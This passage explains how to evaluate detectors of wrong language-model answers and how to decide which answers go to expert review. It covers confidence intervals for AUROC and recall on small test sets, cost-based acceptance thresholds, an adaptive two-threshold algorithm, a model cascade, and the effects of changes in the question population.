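A technical answer can be partly right, such as one that gives the correct drug with the wrong dose, or the correct pipe diameter without the pressure limit. With yes-or-no labels, a grader has to mark such an answer right or wrong, and Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that these labels can't record how serious an error is. AA-Omniscience has a separate mark for partly correct answers, but calculating an AUROC requires two groups, so someone still has to decide which group those answers go in. If the estimate will be used to decide whether a person reviews the answer, it seems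 sensible to mark an answer wrong if it contains any error that would change what the user does.

### How much 100 to 250 questions can show

Several experiments use between 100 and 250 questions. Li and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for some of their results by repeatedly resampling the test answers, and these intervals give a rough idea of how precise results from test sets of this size are.

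| Test set | Answers | Detector | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 33 | SelfCheckGPT | 0.526 | 0.309 to 0.761 |
| SVAMP, school mathematics | 140 | P(True) | 0.797 | 0.696 to 0.889 |
| TruthfulQA, misconceptions | 154 | SAPLMA | 0.752 | 0.676 to 0.820 |
| XSum, summaries | 200 | SelfCheckGPT | 0.700 | 0.627 to 0.768 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 1,964 | MIND | 0.860 | 0.846 to 0.876 |

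The number of wrong answers in a test set matters as much as the total number of answers. By a standard approximation, the confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.75 is about ±0.10 for 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and ±0.065 for 250 answers, 75 of them wrong. If only 10% of the answers are wrong, the intervals widen to ±0.16 and ±0.10. Better models make fewer errors, so testing a detector on them takes more questions.

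A small test set affects the recall estimate most, because recall is calculated only from the wrong answers. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and the detector flags six of them. The measured recall is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. If the detector instead flags 15 of 25 wrong answers, the measured recall is still 60% and the interval runs from 39% to 79%. A buyer who sees only the 60% could easily choose a detector that misses most errors.

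Comparing two detectors on the same answers is somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because both are tested on the same hard questions. But none of these intervals accounts for the model giving different answers if it is run again. In the BNY study, that variation alone changed some AUROCs by more than 0.10.

### From an estimate to a decision

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 10% wrong. At the chosen threshold, a detector flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones.

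| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Accepted | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 150 flagged answers, 60 are wrong, so the precision is 40%, close to the 47% in the cardiology audit. The 850 accepted answers still contain 40 errors, an error rate of 4.7%, compared with 10% across all 1,000 answers.

Whether that is good enough depends on what errors and reviews cost. Say an expert's review costs $50 and always finds any error, and an error that gets through costs $1,000. Accepting everything would cost $100,000 in errors, and reviewing everything would cost $50,000. With the detector, 150 reviews cost $7,500 and the 40 missed errors cost $40,000. The total is $47,500, only $2,500 less than reviewing everything. If an error costs $2,000, the total with the detector rises to $87,500, so the firm should review all 1,000 answers instead.

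The general rule is to accept an answer when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, is less than the cost of a review. With the first set of costs, this means accepting answers estimated at 0.95 or above. The rule works only if the estimates are calibrated, and saves money only if many of them fall clearly on one side of 0.95.

Cutting the error rate among accepted answers to 1% at the same false-alarm rate would require a much better detector, one that catches about 92% of the errors. VERDI's flags would come closer. They caught 71% to 88% of a judge's errors when about a fifth of the judge's verdicts went to review, although VERDI had access to the source document.

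The program can also run another check, such as a document search, before accepting an answer or paying an expert. This is worth doing only if the result could change the decision. A search might raise an estimate of 0.90 above the 0.95 threshold, but asking the same model the same question an eleventh time probably won't raise it enough.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out a policy for this choice. A *weak* check takes few resources and gives each answer a score w between 0 and 1. A *strong* check, such as an expert's review, takes many resources and determines whether the answer is correct. For each answer, the policy accepts it, rejects it, or uses the strong check and follows the result.

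They judge a policy by three figures:

- type-I error = wrong answers accepted without a strong check ÷ all wrong answers
- type-II error = correct answers rejected without a strong check ÷ all correct answers
- strong-check frequency = strong checks ÷ all answers

If an expert reviews all 150 flagged answers in the example above, the type-I error is 40 ÷ 100, or 40%. The type-II error is 0, because nothing is rejected without review, and the strong-check frequency is 15%. The 40% type-I error and the 4.7% error rate among accepted answers describe the same 40 mistakes, so it helps to check which figure a supplier is quoting.

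Assume first that w is calibrated. Set the cost of a strong check at 1, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the penalties on the type-I and type-II error rates. The expected costs for an answer with score w are then

accept: (λ₁ ÷ share wrong) × (1 − w)

reject: (λ₂ ÷ share correct) × w

strong check: 1

The best policy takes whichever of the three options has the lowest expected loss. The loss from accepting falls as w rises, and the loss from rejecting falls as w falls, so there are two thresholds with the strong check between them. With 10% of answers wrong, λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 3, the loss from accepting is 20 × (1 − w), which is below the strong check's loss of 1 when w is above 0.95. The loss from rejecting is 3.33 × w, which is below 1 when w is under 0.30. Answers with w from 0.30 to 0.95 go to the expert.

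Calibration alone isn't enough here either, because a weak check that gave every answer 0.90 would send them all to the expert. Many scores also need to be close to 0 or 1, a quality Kiyani and colleagues call *sharpness*.

### Adjusting the thresholds in use

Real scores are rarely calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that doesn't rely on calibration. The user sets targets for the two errors, and the algorithm adjusts the thresholds as results from strong checks arrive.

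With a type-I target of 5%, the acceptance threshold goes up by 0.95 of a step when a strong check finds a wrong answer that scored above it, and down by 0.05 of a step when the wrong answer scored below it. These movements balance when 5% of wrong answers score above the threshold, which is the target.

The algorithm sends a small random share of the confident answers to the strong check, as well as the doubtful ones, because checking only doubtful answers would never reveal its mistakes on the confident ones. If it checks a tenth of the confident answers, each one it checks moves the threshold ten times as far, to account for the nine it didn't check.

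The theorem guarantees that both error rates stay within their targets at every point in the sequence, apart from an allowance for the limited number of answers seen so far. It makes no assumptions about the source of the questions, the model's behavior or the quality of the weak check, though a poor weak check means that more strong checks are needed. On mathematics problems and step-by-step puzzles, the algorithm was about as reliable as running the strong check on every answer, and it used significantly fewer strong checks.

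The guarantee assumes that the strong check is right, which is a safer assumption for a mathematics answer than for a diagnosis. It also limits only the share of wrong answers that the policy accepts, so a large share of the accepted answers can still be wrong. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 very hard questions wrong, a policy with a 5% type-I error rate accepts 45 of the wrong answers. Even if it also accepted all 100 correct answers, 31% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

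### A cascade with a fixed threshold

A telecommunications company might use three stages. A small model on equipment at the edge of the network answers first, a larger model in the cloud takes the questions where the small model's confidence score is low, and an engineer takes those where the larger model's score is also low. Each model's score could be the share of its repeated answers that agree.

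In this invented case, an answer costs 1 cent from the small model, 10 cents from the large model and $50 from the engineer. The small model tries all 1,000 questions and settles 600, the large model tries the remaining 400 and settles 250, and the engineer answers the last 150. The two models together cost $50 and the engineer costs $7,500. Almost all the savings come from sending fewer questions to the engineer, so saving money on the large model makes little sense if it means more referrals. As in the two-stage rule of Xue and colleagues, a confident mistake by the small model is accepted without any check by the later stages.

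The company could fix its thresholds in advance on marked answers instead of adjusting them continually. Suppose it wants to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of accepted answers are wrong. It tries one threshold on a marked set, and 6 of the 300 accepted answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, there would be six or fewer errors only 0.7% of the time, so the threshold passes.

If the company tried 20 thresholds and kept the best, one might pass by luck. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% risk by 20, so that each threshold is tested at a 0.25% risk. To pass, a threshold could then have at most five errors in 300.

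This guarantee covers the error rate among accepted answers, which is what most users care about. But it assumes that future questions come from the same population as the marked ones, that the marks are right, and that neither the models nor the prompts have changed.

### When the questions change

A new release of a telecommunications standard breaks the first of these assumptions. If the model now gets 30% of 1,000 questions wrong, the earlier detector, which catches 60% of errors with 10% false alarms, flags 180 of the 300 errors and 70 of the 700 correct answers. The 750 accepted answers contain 120 errors, so their error rate has risen from 4.7% to 16%, even though the detector and threshold are the same.

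In practice, the recall of a consistency check may also fall, because a model that has learned the old release thoroughly will keep repeating its outdated figures.

The adjusting algorithm can recover from this, because its random strong checks will eventually find the new errors. But its guarantee applies to the whole sequence of answers, so the overall error rate can stay within the target even when the algorithm does badly on recent answers. Suppose it accepts 10 of the first 1,000 wrong answers, and then all 40 wrong answers about the new release. The type-I error is 50 ÷ 1,040, or 4.8%, still within a 5% target. An operator who knows that a standard has changed would do better to send every answer about it to an engineer until there are enough marked answers to set a new threshold.
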